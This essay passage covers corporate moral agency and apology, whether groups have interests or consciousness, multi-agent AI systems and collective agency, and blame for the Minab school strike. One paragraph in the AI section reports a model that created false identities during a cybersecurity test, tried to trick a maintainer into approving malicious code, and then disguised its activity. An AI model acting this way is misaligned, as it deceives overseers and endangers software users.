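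The Herald prosecution would still have failed under the 2026 rule (section 250). The rule makes more people's crimes count as the company's, but one of them still has to commit a crime, and the court convicted nobody. Because the company's guilt always comes from a guilty person, Velasquez or Margolis could accept the rule as a legal convention. Only the 2007 Act deals with a failure spread across an organisation. It lets a jury find the organisation guilty when no individual is, much as French and Pettit recommend.

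A court can apply either statute without accepting that companies have minds. A gross breach of duty is a failure to meet a standard, and jurors can find one without deciding what the company believed or wanted. When they consider its "attitudes", they can look at what managers said and tolerated. In a 1995 case about a company's knowledge, the judge Lord Hoffmann came very close to Ludwig's view of institutions when he said that there was "no such thing as the company as such", only rules about whose acts and knowledge count as the company's.

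American courts have sometimes used a different rule, adding together what various employees know and treating the total as the company's knowledge. A bank can then be held to know something that no single employee knows. English courts have rejected this rule. The courts disagree about when a company should answer for what its employees know, and a judge can take either side without believing that the company itself knows anything.

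## Mitsubishi's apology: whether a company has interests or feelings of its own

A court can convict a company without asking whether it feels anything, but an apology seems to need feeling. On 19 July 2015, seven executives of Mitsubishi Materials bowed to James Murphy, an American in his nineties, in a private room in Los Angeles. Murphy had been a prisoner of war in Japan, where a Mitsubishi company forced him and several hundred other Americans to work in its copper mine at Osarizawa in 1944 and 1945. The company, not the army, controlled the prisoners' lives there. It allowed them two hours of heating a day, and many died of pneumonia.

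In *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, LeBar (2019) asks who apologised. The seven people in the room hadn't run the mine, and the company that had (called Mitsubishi Minerals in the paper) can't bow. If the company also feels nothing, it is hard to see how it could have the kind of relationship with Murphy that an apology is supposed to repair.

### Who was sorry?

In 2009 the Japanese ambassador apologised to "many people", including prisoners of war, but Murphy and many other former prisoners turned their backs and walked out. In 2015 the executives apologised to Murphy in person for specific acts, such as withholding food, water and medicine. Their spokesman, Kimura, said, "I feel a pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being." Murphy said he hadn't expected so much feeling.

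LeBar thinks that this success is awkward for anyone who believes both of the following.

- A company is itself a full member of the moral community, in addition to the people in it.
- Full members can exchange resentment, remorse, apology and forgiveness with one another.

The remorse in that room seems to have belonged to seven human beings. If Mitsubishi can't feel remorse, either it is not a full member or full members don't need such feelings.

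Deborah Tollefsen has suggested that employees can feel things on a company's behalf, much as she would feel embarrassed for her husband if he slipped and fell. LeBar answers that she can imagine herself in her husband's position because he has a point of view, which Mitsubishi lacks.

LeBar prefers to extend French's theory of corporate decisions. On that theory, a manager's signature counts as the company's sale if the company's rules give it that status. Likewise, an executive's remorse might count as the company's remorse if the company has authorised that executive to express it. This explains why these seven executives, but not seven from some other firm, could apologise for events long before they joined.

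But LeBar offers this as a point about how we interpret what people do, not about what exists. A feeling authorised by a company is still some person's feeling. Margolis could accept the whole account, which explains how a company can apologise but leaves open whether anything can go well or badly for the company itself.

### What an interest is

Margolis's argument against collective agents needs the premise that only individual human beings have interests. Whether that is true depends on what an interest is, and there are at least three accounts of that.

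**Experiences.** On this account, a being has interests if some of its experiences feel good or bad to it. A cat has an interest in not being scalded because scalding hurts. A company would therefore have to be conscious to have interests.

**Goals.** Many philosophers think that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. If getting what one wants is all that matters, anything with goals has interests, and List thinks that companies have goals. But very simple things can have goals in List's thin sense. A thermostat arguably has one, yet warming the room does not benefit it. The same difficulty arises for AI systems. Someone who holds this view therefore has to say which goals matter. Feinberg's answer is that they must belong to a life of wishes and urges, which suggests that having interests may require experience.

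A company that needs cash, like an oak that needs water, has a condition that people can maintain or damage, and accountants are quite good at telling an ailing company from a healthy one. If having such a condition were enough for having interests, the Taj Mahal would have interests too. One could also require that the thing maintain itself, as an oak does when it sends out roots and a company does when it borrows money and replaces its staff. That excludes buildings but still includes tumours, which surgeons remove without considering what is good for the tumour.

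| Account of interests | Cat | Oak | Company | Taj Mahal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiences that feel good or bad | yes | no | only if it is conscious | no |
| Goals that others can frustrate | yes | doubtful | yes, if groups have goals | no |
| A condition that others can damage | yes | yes | yes | yes, unless it must maintain itself |

The cat has interests on every account, so Margolis has to rely on the narrower claim that no group has interests. That claim is plausible if interests require experience. It is false if having a condition is enough, and probably false if having goals is enough.

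### An offer that suits everybody

People often speak of a company's interest when they mean the interests of its shareholders or staff. To find out whether a company also has interests of its own, we need a case in which its interest differs from that of everyone connected with it.

Suppose Acme makes industrial chemicals on a site beside a river. As a business it is worth £12 million, but a rival offers £20 million for the site and plans to close the works. The shareholders would gain £8 million. The rival would give every employee a better job, supply Acme's customers more cheaply and pay its creditors in full. The neighbours would get a cleaner river. But Acme has a policy of staying independent. Its founders adopted the policy to please a bank that no longer exists, and they have since sold their shares and forgotten about it. The directors think their job is to apply company policy,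 so they turn the offer down without asking anybody.

Acme has achieved its goal of staying independent, and it has survived. So on the goal and condition accounts, the refusal was in Acme's interest, although it was against the interest of every human being involved. This difference follows from the kind of gap Pettit describes between a group's aims and its members' aims.

But if the directors later learned the facts, it is hard to think why they would hesitate to sell. Nobody would say they owed it to Acme to weigh its survival against the £8 million and the river. Similarly, English company law requires directors to promote a company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole. So a company can have an "interest" of its own in the sense of a goal or a condition, but nobody seems to have a reason to protect such an interest for the company's sake.

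### Could a company be conscious?

If experience is what matters, the premise about groups is false only if some groups are conscious. Pettit once wrote that groups neither perceive nor feel anything, but in "Consciousness Incorporated" (2018) he argued that they can be conscious in some sense. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), finds it hard to tell exactly which sense Pettit means. Pettit hopes for a mild sense that is interesting to philosophers but not too "challenging and mysterious".

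In one mild sense, which the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness, information is conscious when it is available for reasoning, speech and action. A fall in sales might count once the board has the figures and every department is planning around them. If Pettit means something like this, he may well be right, but it doesn't give a company interests on the experience account, because information can be available throughout a company without the company feeling anything.

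Schwitzgebel himself defends the much stronger claim that if materialism is true, the United States probably has experiences. He argues that consciousness would then depend on how matter is organised, and the United States is an enormously complicated system that takes in information and responds to it. *Zombies Incorporated*, an article on the moral standing of companies, replies that we should give up any theory with this result, because companies are so unlikely to be conscious. This hardly answers Schwitzgebel, who wants to know what justifies our confidence that such groups are not conscious.

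List does offer a reason for his tentative conclusion that existing groups lack experience. He draws on integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how tightly a system integrates its information. Two colleagues in a meeting exchange a few words a second, far less information than passes between the halves of one brain. Bryce Huebner similarly suspects that a conscious group would need connections between people that only enormous technical advances could provide. This is a better reply, though it depends on theories of consciousness that many scientists dispute.

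Stephanie Collins suggests instead that a company can feel things through its members. The Los Angeles meeting seems to fit this, since people there felt real remorse for what the company had done. But if Kimura's pain is also Mitsubishi's, there is still only one pain, and counting it again for the company would not give the company a stake of its own.

### Zombie agents

*Zombies Incorporated* argues that if companies have no experiences, they cannot be agents in the way that people are. The title comes from a thought experiment that David Chalmers made famous, about a being physically identical to a person but with no experience. The argument runs roughly like this.

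1. A state is a mental state only if its owner could experience it. (Beliefs can be unconscious, but it must be possible for them to become conscious.)
2. A company can't experience anything.
3. So a company has no beliefs, desires or intentions, only states that do similar work.
4. So a company imitates an agent of the human kind without being one.

This is the best help that Margolis could get. His argument seemed to need "interest" to mean a goal in one premise and a felt stake in the other. If intending anything requires a capacity for experience, then the two premises can be about the same thing. (A creature whose experiences were all neutral would be an exception, but companies are not like that either.)

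The argument depends on its first step, which functionalists such as List reject. *Zombies Incorporated* concedes that states which function as beliefs and desires give companies the rudiments of "an important form of agency", and it defines a "standard agent" as one with a psychology of the human type. List could agree that companies are not standard agents, but he would deny that only standard agents literally intend things. I don't see how to settle this without an independent argument that beliefs need experience, and the article mostly relies on other philosophers for that.

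It does supply an argument from morality, built on cases where we may treat companies worse than people.

- A president has to settle a wage dispute. The employees want a 5 per cent rise, and the companies want to invest the money. Either decision would satisfy desires to the same extent, and nothing else turns on it. Most of us would side with the employees.
- A coal company pollutes more than its share and spreads falsehoods about the climate. A government may shut it down or break it up. No government may kill or maim a driver who does equal damage and tells the same lies.

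The article's argument is that if companies were agents just like us, we would owe them the same concern, and we don't. The cases are convincing, but they show only that companies' desires count for little. A being could intend things and have no claim on our concern, which is roughly how Lovett and Riedener see organisations. So the cases support the premise that groups lack morally important interests, but not the conclusion that groups never act.

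The article doesn't recommend that we stop blaming companies. It compares blaming them to telling off a small child for eating a sweet the child couldn't resist. The blame is a bluff, but it may improve what happens next time.

### Guilt without the pang

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, deny that any bluff is necessary. They ask what role guilt and indignation play in a responsible person, and whether something in a company could play the same role. People who feel guilty believe they are to blame. They keep their attention on what they did, accept criticism, make amends and try to change, and they do at least some of this because they did wrong and not just to improve their standing.

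In Björnsson and Hess's example, a competitor called B-Corp accuses Acme of polluting a river. Acme's records suggest that the charge is true, and the board votes to accept responsibility. Because Acme's policy is to make amends when it is responsible, even at a cost, it reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires consultants to find the fault, gives money to environmental causes and starts an expensive clean-up. The consultants then discover that the pollution came from B-Corp, which had tried to shift the blame. Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the evidence and considers how to retaliate. Björnsson and Hess call these reactions moral equivalents of guilt and indignation. Acme could react in these ways without any employee feeling either emotion, or even believing that Acme was at fault.

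They answer the objection that guilt is supposed to hurt. When a company sets out to change its values, the new values will conflict with its old habits and plans. This conflict resembles pain in that it disrupts the company's work and the company has reason to avoid it.

That answer seems the weakest part of their case. A new accounting system can also disrupt a company that would rather avoid the disruption, and nobody who had lost a friend in the mine would take comfort from it. Shoemaker (2019), quoted by LeBar, writes that "it's the remorse we're really after". For Shoemaker, remorse is a painful recognition of what I did to you, seen from your side. Acme could pay for the clean-up and rewrite its rules without anyone seeing the river from the point of view of the people who fished there. LeBar thinks Murphy was satisfied because living people in front of him felt something.

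LeBar also doubts that companies can have an equivalent of the indignation we feel on behalf of strangers, such as the victims of a distant dictator. Björnsson and Hess have an easy reply. Amnesty International's decision structure exists to produce just this reaction, and it would keep producing letters of protest even when the staff were bored rather than indignant.

The objection about remorse shows that victims want something a company can't give, but it doesn't show that the company is blameless. Shoemaker's title, *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, names a possible middle position, that a company can deserve blame although it can't respond to blame as we want a wrongdoer to.

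It also does not follow that a company's apology is always hollow. According to *Corporate Sincerity*, a company is sincere when it means a statement to express certain values and those values actually guide both its decisions and the statement. By that test, the bows in Los Angeles are only part of the evidence. Mitsubishi had wanted to know beforehand that Murphy would accept the apology, which looks like caution. In 2016 it agreed to apologise to and compensate Chinese people whom it had also used as forced labour, which suggests that it was applying a policy.

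Björnsson and Hess claim only that if companies can have beliefs and desires because some of their states function as beliefs and desires do, then they can have guilt in the same way. They admit that a reader who finds corporate guilt absurd may conclude from this that companies have no beliefs either. *Zombies Incorporated* argues in roughly this way.

### What people find natural to say

Margolis held that talk of a company's beliefs and feelings is a figure of speech. If so, we might expect ordinary speakers to notice. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) gave people ten sentences about a company called Acme Corp. and asked them to rate how each one sounded, from 1 ("weird") to 7 ("natural"). The five sentences about beliefs, intentions and the like had average ratings between 5.2 and 6.6, while the five about experiences had averages between 2.1 and 4.7.

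In *How to Study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Sytsma and Machery repeated the test with 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh and got a similar split. They gave another 22 people sentences about what Acme does. The table shows some of the results.

| "Acme Corporation ..." | Type of sentence | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| intends to release a new product this January | mental, no experience | 6.5 |
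| believes that its profit margin will soon increase | mental, no experience | 5.8 |
| is experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising | experience | 4.0 |
| is now experiencing great joy | experience | 2.9 |
| is feeling excruciating pain | experience | 1.6 |
| is building a new factory | behaviour | 6.7 |
| is eating a burrito with hot sauce | behaviour | 1.2 |

Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have an idea of conscious experience and don't apply it to groups. In a second comparison that they used to support this, people rated "Acme regrets its recent decision" 6.1 but "Acme is feeling regret" only 2.8. They rated "is upset about the court's recent ruling" 5.3 and "is feeling upset" 1.9.

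Sytsma and Machery object that people may reject "great joy" because a company can't smile, laugh or wag a tail, and not because they think Acme has no conscious experience. Knobe and Prinz had tried to answer this point by imagining a company that acts much as depressed people do. When cash runs low, its departments all stop work and brood on their mistakes. But the people in the experiment read nothing about such a company, and we can't assume they imagined one.

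The second comparison has a simpler flaw, since only the sentences without "feeling" say what Acme regrets or is upset about. In later studies with better-matched sentences, the difference disappeared. For example, people judged "Microsoft is depressed" and "Microsoft is feeling depressed" about equally acceptable. Oddly, even Knobe and Prinz found that the average rose from 2.9 to 3.9 when they changed "experiencing a sudden urge" to "feeling a sudden urge".

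In *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian (2010) also found a difference between cultures. Americans and people in Hong Kong were both more willing to ascribe experiences to individuals than to groups, but the gap was smaller in Hong Kong. A study by Mark Phelan, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suggests that when people accept that a company is sad, they may mean only that some people who work there are sad. That would be the distributive reading, as in "the crew ate at six".

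These experiments are evidence about what English sentences mean and which ones people find normal. They are weak evidence against the view that "the company intends" is a *conscious* figure of speech. People find the phrase ordinary, but dead metaphors sound natural too. People would probably also rate "the market is nervous" as normal, and nobody concludes from it that markets have feelings.

Research on how people use the word "intentionally" is more direct evidence of its meaning. Malle (2010), in *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents*, reports that people call an action intentional when they find five things: a desire for some outcome, a belief that the action will lead to it, an intention, skill, and awareness of what one is doing. The list doesn't include pleasure or pain, so the ordinary meaning of the word doesn't obviously support Margolis's claim that an agent needs a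 felt stake in what it does, though someone could argue that awareness involves experience.

None of this could show whether Acme has intentions. Even if everybody in Pittsburgh and Hong Kong agreed that it does, they might all be wrong, as people once were when they thought the sun went round the earth.

### Agents without rights

Thomas Donaldson proposed a compromise in *Corporations and Morality* (1982), arguing that companies are moral agents but not moral persons. To be a moral agent, a company must be able to use moral reasons in its decisions, and its decision-making must control its policies and rules as well as its particular acts. Many companies meet both conditions. But a person also has rights, such as the right to vote, that it would be absurd to give to a company. Donaldson also thought that French had made moral personhood too easy to attain by basing it on intention, since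 a cat intends to catch a mouse but is not a moral agent.

As they stand, these arguments don't establish the compromise. The cat example shows that intention isn't enough for moral agency, but French could add a capacity for moral reasoning to his requirements, as Pettit does, and still call companies persons. Companies can't vote, but neither can children or foreign visitors, and they are persons. Kenneth Silver argues that companies might have the same moral standing as people but need different rights, because they value different things, such as the security of their assets.

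French defined a moral person as a proper subject of judgments about responsibility, praise and blame. On that definition, a moral agent that isn't a moral person is a contradiction. Donaldson must mean something else by "person", roughly a being with the full set of human rights, so he needs to explain why companies lack that full set when they can reason morally and we can hold them to account.

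The experience account of interests could explain why companies never get the vote. A child who can't vote yet still has a life that bad government can ruin, and will get the vote on growing up. A company doesn't get it however mature its procedures become, because bad government can hurt nobody there except its members. This also answers John Hasnas's argument that if companies are the agents Pettit describes, and if everyone whose interests a government affects should have a say in it, then companies should vote. Hasnas leaves open whether that is a reason to give companies the vote or to doubt the theory. But if companies have no interests of the kind that matter, the principle doesn't apply to them, and they can be agents without being entitled to vote.

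So Donaldson's conclusion may be right even though his arguments for it fail. It depends on the same premise about groups that Margolis used, together with the claim that agents need not have interests. Björnsson and Hess, who argue that companies are moral agents, also deny that their argument shows that companies are moral patients.

Companies have legal rights, including some that look personal. In *Citizens United* (2010) the US Supreme Court held that the government may not limit what corporations spend independently on political speech. Supporters can defend the decision by appealing to the rights of the members who speak through the corporation, or of the voters who want to hear them, without thinking that the corporation has anything to say for its own sake. Opponents can argue about those same rights.

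## AI systems made of several models, and teams of people and software

A company consists of people who have interests, even if the company itself may have none. An AI system made of several models has no such people inside it. Engineers built it and a customer set it to work, but if it does harm, perhaps none of them chose or foresaw what it did. Some philosophers who think that companies are agents now ask whether these systems are agents too, and whether it makes sense to blame them.

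### One model in charge of others

*How we built our multi-agent research system*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2025, describes a system that uses several of the company's Claude models at once to answer research questions. Claude models are language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can use tools such as web search.

1. A lead model reads the user's question, makes a plan and saves the plan in a separate memory, since it can keep only a limited amount of text in view.
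2. It starts several other models, called subagents, usually three to five at a time. Each gets an objective, a format for its answer, advice about tools and sources, and the limits of its task.
3. Each subagent searches, assesses the results and searches again. It works from its own instructions and results, and can't coordinate with the others.
4. The subagents send back their findings, which are much shorter than what they read.
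5. The lead model combines the findings and decides whether to start more subagents or stop.
6. Another model matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

When Anthropic asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, this team of models found them and a single model failed. On the company's own research test, the team did 90.2 per cent better than its lead model alone. But it also processed about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic thinks such systems succeed mainly because they can process that much text. Teamwork may therefore explain less of the advantage than the word "team" suggests.

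If two subagents return different figures, the lead model has to choose between them, because the subagents don't vote or argue. In the terms of the List-Pettit theorem, the system gives up anonymity by letting one member decide, so it can't contradict itself in the way the three judges did. But the lead model sees only summaries of the subagents' work when it decides.

Early versions coordinated badly. When the lead model told subagents to research the semiconductor shortage without giving details, one researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead model couldn't redirect the subagents while they were working, and had to wait for the slowest. Anthropic expected later systems to relax these limits, and some have. In February 2026 it added agent teams to its programming tool Claude Code, in which models can message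 one another directly and claim jobs from a shared list. This makes the team more likely to do something that no single model planned.

### Which of them is the agent?

Suppose a user asks the research system about a company's directors. One subagent confuses two people with the same name and reports that a director has a conviction for fraud. The lead model includes the claim in the answer.

The subagent made the mistake. By List's definition it may well be an agent, since it had a goal, something like beliefs and a way of acting on them. The lead model wrote the false sentence without having seen the evidence. Only the system as a whole both gathered the evidence and gave the answer. Anthropic wrote the instructions that all the models follow and decided how much checking they do, but nobody at the company had heard of the director.

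More than one of these can be an agent, just as a company and its employees can. But there is less reason to count the whole system as a further agent if the lead model makes all the decisions. Pettit accepts that a dictatorship's decisions are the dictator's, and the 2025 system looks rather like a dictatorship. The case for counting the whole system as an agent is stronger when the models divide the work among themselves.

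Even the parts are hard to count, because several subagents may be copies of one model running at the same time with different instructions. If an agent is defined by its beliefs and goals, the copies seem to be different agents, because each has a different task and learns different things. But they will also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among three copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among three people.

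Under French's theory, the false accusation might count as Anthropic's own act. He holds that a company acts through whoever follows its procedures and carries out its policy, and this could easily be extended from employees to software. But accusing the wrong person was not Anthropic's policy, just as sailing with open doors was not the ferry company's. French would have to argue, as he did about unintended harm, that Anthropic was willing to run the risk.

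### List: two kinds of artificial agent

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, treats organisations and AI systems as two kinds of non-human agent that can pursue goals and make a large difference to people's lives. He says agency can run on at least three kinds of hardware: biological in animals, electronic in robots and social in organisations. He even suggests that a company is a special case of artificial intelligence, with people as its hardware.

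His reason for thinking that such agents are real, and not just a way of speaking, goes roughly like this.

1. We can't make sense of how some organisations behave unless we treat them as agents with goals.
2. If we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has the property. (Physicists believe in gravity for this kind of reason.)
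3. So we have a provisional reason to believe that these organisations are agents.

List thinks the same reasoning covers AI systems that are sufficiently autonomous. Moen rejects the first premise for groups, because he thinks the members' motives explain what a group does. This objection is harder to make about the research system, which contains no people whose motives could explain what it does. An engineer could trace every calculation and still have no useful explanation of why it looked up one director and not another. But a sceptic could appeal to the goals of the separate models. Each model would then be an agent, and the team's work would be only their joint activity, as Ludwig says of the crew of the Enola Gay.

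List points out that a group's attitudes supervene on facts about its members, whereas an AI system's attitudes don't supervene on facts about its designers. The designers only caused the system to be as it is, and List compares them to the parents of an adult child. A team of models raises both issues, since we can ask whether its decisions are anything more than the decisions of its models, and whether the people who trained the models should answer for what the models decide.

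In a later paper he extends the argument to free will. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions.

- *Intentional agency.* The system acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* It has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control.* Its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. If they had been absent, it would not have acted that way, and if they were present in similar circumstances, it would act that way again.

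The lead model seems to meet the second condition when it chooses between starting three subagents and starting ten. One objection is that a computer's state at one moment may fix its next state, which leaves it no alternatives. List answers that this is true only when we describe the computer in terms of its electrical circuits. The same plan is compatible with many states of the circuits, and these can lead to different actions. So the system can have alternatives at the level of plans and goals even if everything at the level of circuits is fixed. Whether these alternatives are the ones that matter for free will is an old dispute, but List's answer is no worse for computers than for brains.

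List avoids attributing free will to everything by requiring that treating a system as a chooser explain its behavior clearly better than any other approach. A thermostat fails this test, though he has elsewhere allowed that it may be an agent in a trivial sense. A simple chess computer also fails, because a rule that links each position to a move explains its behavior just as well. This makes free will depend partly on how complicated a system is, which may seem odd. List can reply that the need to explain a system as a chooser is only evidence of free will, not what free will consists in.

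He doesn't claim to have shown that any existing AI system has free will, and he doesn't think free will is enough for moral responsibility. On his account, great apes probably have free will but aren't to blame for what they do, because they can't judge what is right or wrong.

### When several agents count as one

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test for when a collection of models becomes a single agent. They worry that simple AI systems might accidentally form a larger agent with abilities and goals that none of them has alone. On their definition, a group is a collective agent when we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal.

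Their first tool is the causal game, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. It also represents the policy behind each decision, which is the rule for making it. In the simplest version, a decision-maker counts as an agent with the utility function *U* (a measure of how good each outcome is) if, in every situation *c*, it adopts a policy *s* that gives the highest expected value of *U*.

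This condition alone is too easy to meet. Even a stone maximizes a utility function that values every outcome equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore distinguish non-trivial agents, whose behavior differs between at least some situations.

The other tool, causal abstraction, compares a detailed model *L*, which shows all the separate agents, with a simpler model *H*, which might show only one. Let *i* be a change that someone makes to the detailed model, such as a change in what earns a reward. Let ω translate changes from *L* into *H*, and τ translate outcomes. Leaving out the probabilities, the simple model is a valid summary if, for every change that ω covers,

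τ(outcome of *L* after *i*) = outcome of *H* after ω(*i*).

We must get the same result whether we make the change in detail and then summarise the outcome, or summarise the change and then use the simple model. A model that only fits the group's past behaviour could fail this test as soon as something changes.

The main example is a common design for systems that learn from rewards, made up of an actor and a critic. The actor chooses an action, which affects the state of the world and therefore whether a reward arrives. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor's only goal is to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's only goal is to predict accurately. The system as a whole seems to be trying to get the reward, even though neither part is.

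Suppose there are two actions and two states. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 leads to it with probability 0.8. At first the chance of a reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. (The numbers are only for illustration.) An accurate critic predicts

- for action 0: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26
- for action 1: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74

and the actor chooses action 1. Now swap the rewards, so that state 0 is the better one. The critic's predictions swap as well, and the actor chooses action 0. A single agent who wanted only the reward would have made the same choice both times. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the probabilities are, so the model with one reward-seeking agent is a valid summary of the model with two.

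The result depends on the critic adjusting to the change. If someone had frozen its predictions beforehand, the actor would have kept choosing action 1 after the swap, and the summary would have failed. The paper proves more generally that, under certain conditions, if none of the parts changes its policy when circumstances change, the whole can't be a non-trivial agent either.

It is less clear that the actor and critic form a *collective* agent in the philosophers' sense. The simple model leaves out the critic and keeps the actor's choice, so we could also say that the actor pursues the reward with the critic as a good adviser.

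Another example shows that a common goal isn't enough to make two agents act as one. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get 1 point if they both choose 0, 2 points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can do better by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent who controlled both choices would pick 1 for both, so modeling the two as one agent can give the wrong prediction, even though both are rational and have exactly the same goal.

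Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens decide how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. The table compares the errors in these predictions with those of a forecast that ignored the changes.

| How each country decides | Change in prediction error |
| --- | --- |
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty worthwhile | 95.0 per cent lower |
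| The median vote wins | 88.6 per cent lower |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 9.3 per cent higher |

The first result was almost guaranteed, because that procedure maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, which has the same mathematical form as one agent's utility. The result for median voting is more informative, because it suggests that being a collective agent can be a matter of degree and depends on the procedure as well as the members.

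By this test, the early research system was not much of an agent when it studied the semiconductor shortage. A single researcher who wanted a good answer would not have done the same searches twice. We can explain the duplication only by looking at the subagents, which couldn't see one another's work, much as Moen explains a strange verdict by looking at the separate judges.

Moen could accept every result in the paper and still say that the simple model is useful only for prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they say that agency may involve more than rational, goal-driven behaviour. They add to List's argument a way to test whether describing a group as one agent works, and which changes make that description stop working.

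### Agents in morals and in law

Someone who asks whether an AI system is an agent may also want to know whether it can sign a contract or deserves blame. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates such questions by classifying agents as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Fourie then rates how widely people accept each of the eight resulting combinations.

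| | Moral agent | Legal agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One human being | conventional | conventional |
| Several human beings, such as a nation | contested | contested |
| A non-human collective, such as a company | contested | conventional |
| One non-human, such as an animal or an AI system | controversial | controversial |

A legal agent can create rights and duties by what it does, for example by signing a lease. A legal person need only be able to *have* rights and duties, so a newborn baby is a legal person but not a legal agent. On Fourie's account, moral agency concerns intentions and motives, so a company can be a legal agent whether or not it is a moral one.

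Fourie also leaves open the possibility that the law might one day treat an AI system as a legal agent without anyone supposing that it is a moral agent. One reason is an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. During a cybersecurity test, an Anthropic model called Mythos 5 created several false identities and tried to trick the person in charge of some software into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie thinks that if a system did damage in this way and no particular human decision explained it, it might be useful to hold the system liable as well as its developers, but not instead of them.

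It is unclear what holding a team of models liable would involve. A subagent that stops running after filing its report can't pay damages. List suggests that assets or insurance could cover the damages an AI system owes, but then people would pay the premiums, as they pay a company's fines.

Fourie reserves "human" for agents made up only of human beings, so a team of models and a team of people and software would both count as non-human collectives, as companies do. But legislatures have made companies legal agents by statute, and a team doesn't become a legal agent just by sharing this classification.

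### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The American broadcaster KEYT reported that Iranian state media put the deaths at 168 children and 14 adults. Other counts are lower. A Bloomberg investigation found that the strike killed at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the administration.

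By mid-October the Pentagon still hadn't published the official findings. The public knows of them only through unnamed officials and other sources who spoke to reporters.

- In March, officials told reporters that a preliminary investigation had found the United States responsible. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.
- In April, investigators submitted their findings to Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. An official later explained the delay by saying that the failures went back years and needed more study.
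- On 19 May, the head of Central Command said that the full investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) records.
- In July, members of Congress demanded the findings, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.
- In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said that the Pentagon would hold the report back until after the November elections.

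President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain, and then said he would accept the investigation's results, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The Associated Press (2026) reported that by early July the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

The campaign relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from many sources and helps officers decide what to attack. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that Maven had identified top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons. That doesn't show that Maven picked out the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had looked into whether AI was at fault, and that Anthropic's Claude, which worked with Maven, helped to identify points of interest but did not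 directly create targets.

Most accounts agree that old data was a large part of the cause. Central Command used coordinates based on outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and officers believed the site was an Iranian naval base. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying it as a school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings appeared within the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, so if those sources are right, at least some of the software worked as intended and people overrode it.

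According to the Bloomberg investigation, the unpublished review also mentions staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. This makes AI one factor among several, a weaker claim than the one in the newsletter's title, and relying too much on a tool is something that people do.

### Who might be to blame

List holds people responsible for harm that an AI system does only insofar as they knowingly operated the system, authorised its use, or designed it. He gives a matching list for organisations. The three roles fit Minab fairly well, although they leave out people who only supply information.

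| Who | Role | Possible fault | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Intelligence Agency staff | supplied the data | left old information in the databases | A spokesperson pointed to the analysts' thorough work. |
| Officials who prepared the targets | operating | ignored warnings to check the data | The sources are anonymous. |
| Commanders who approved the strike | authorising | didn't ask how old the intelligence was | It isn't public what anyone told them. |
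| Officials who cut the civilian-protection staff | organisational design | removed people who might have caught the error | Nobody can be sure that those people would have caught it. |
| Palantir and other software makers | system design | made it too easy to rely on unchecked data | It isn't public what the review found about the software. |

Nobody has produced evidence that any of these people meant to hit a school, so the rules for dividing blame over Dresden, where the crews burned the city on purpose, are hard to apply here. Miller's example of a raid in which pilots destroy a town because of a typing error is a closer match. What Miller calls caretaker responsibility, the duty to keep a group's rules safe, would fall on whoever let staff dismiss a warning without checking the data.

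If anyone ignored the warnings, they would seem more to blame than the people who supplied the old data. Every large database contains mistakes, and the warnings existed because somebody had foreseen this. How much blame the commanders deserve depends on what they knew. If they saw a list of targets with no sign of the data's age, some of the blame shifts to whoever prepared the list or designed the display.

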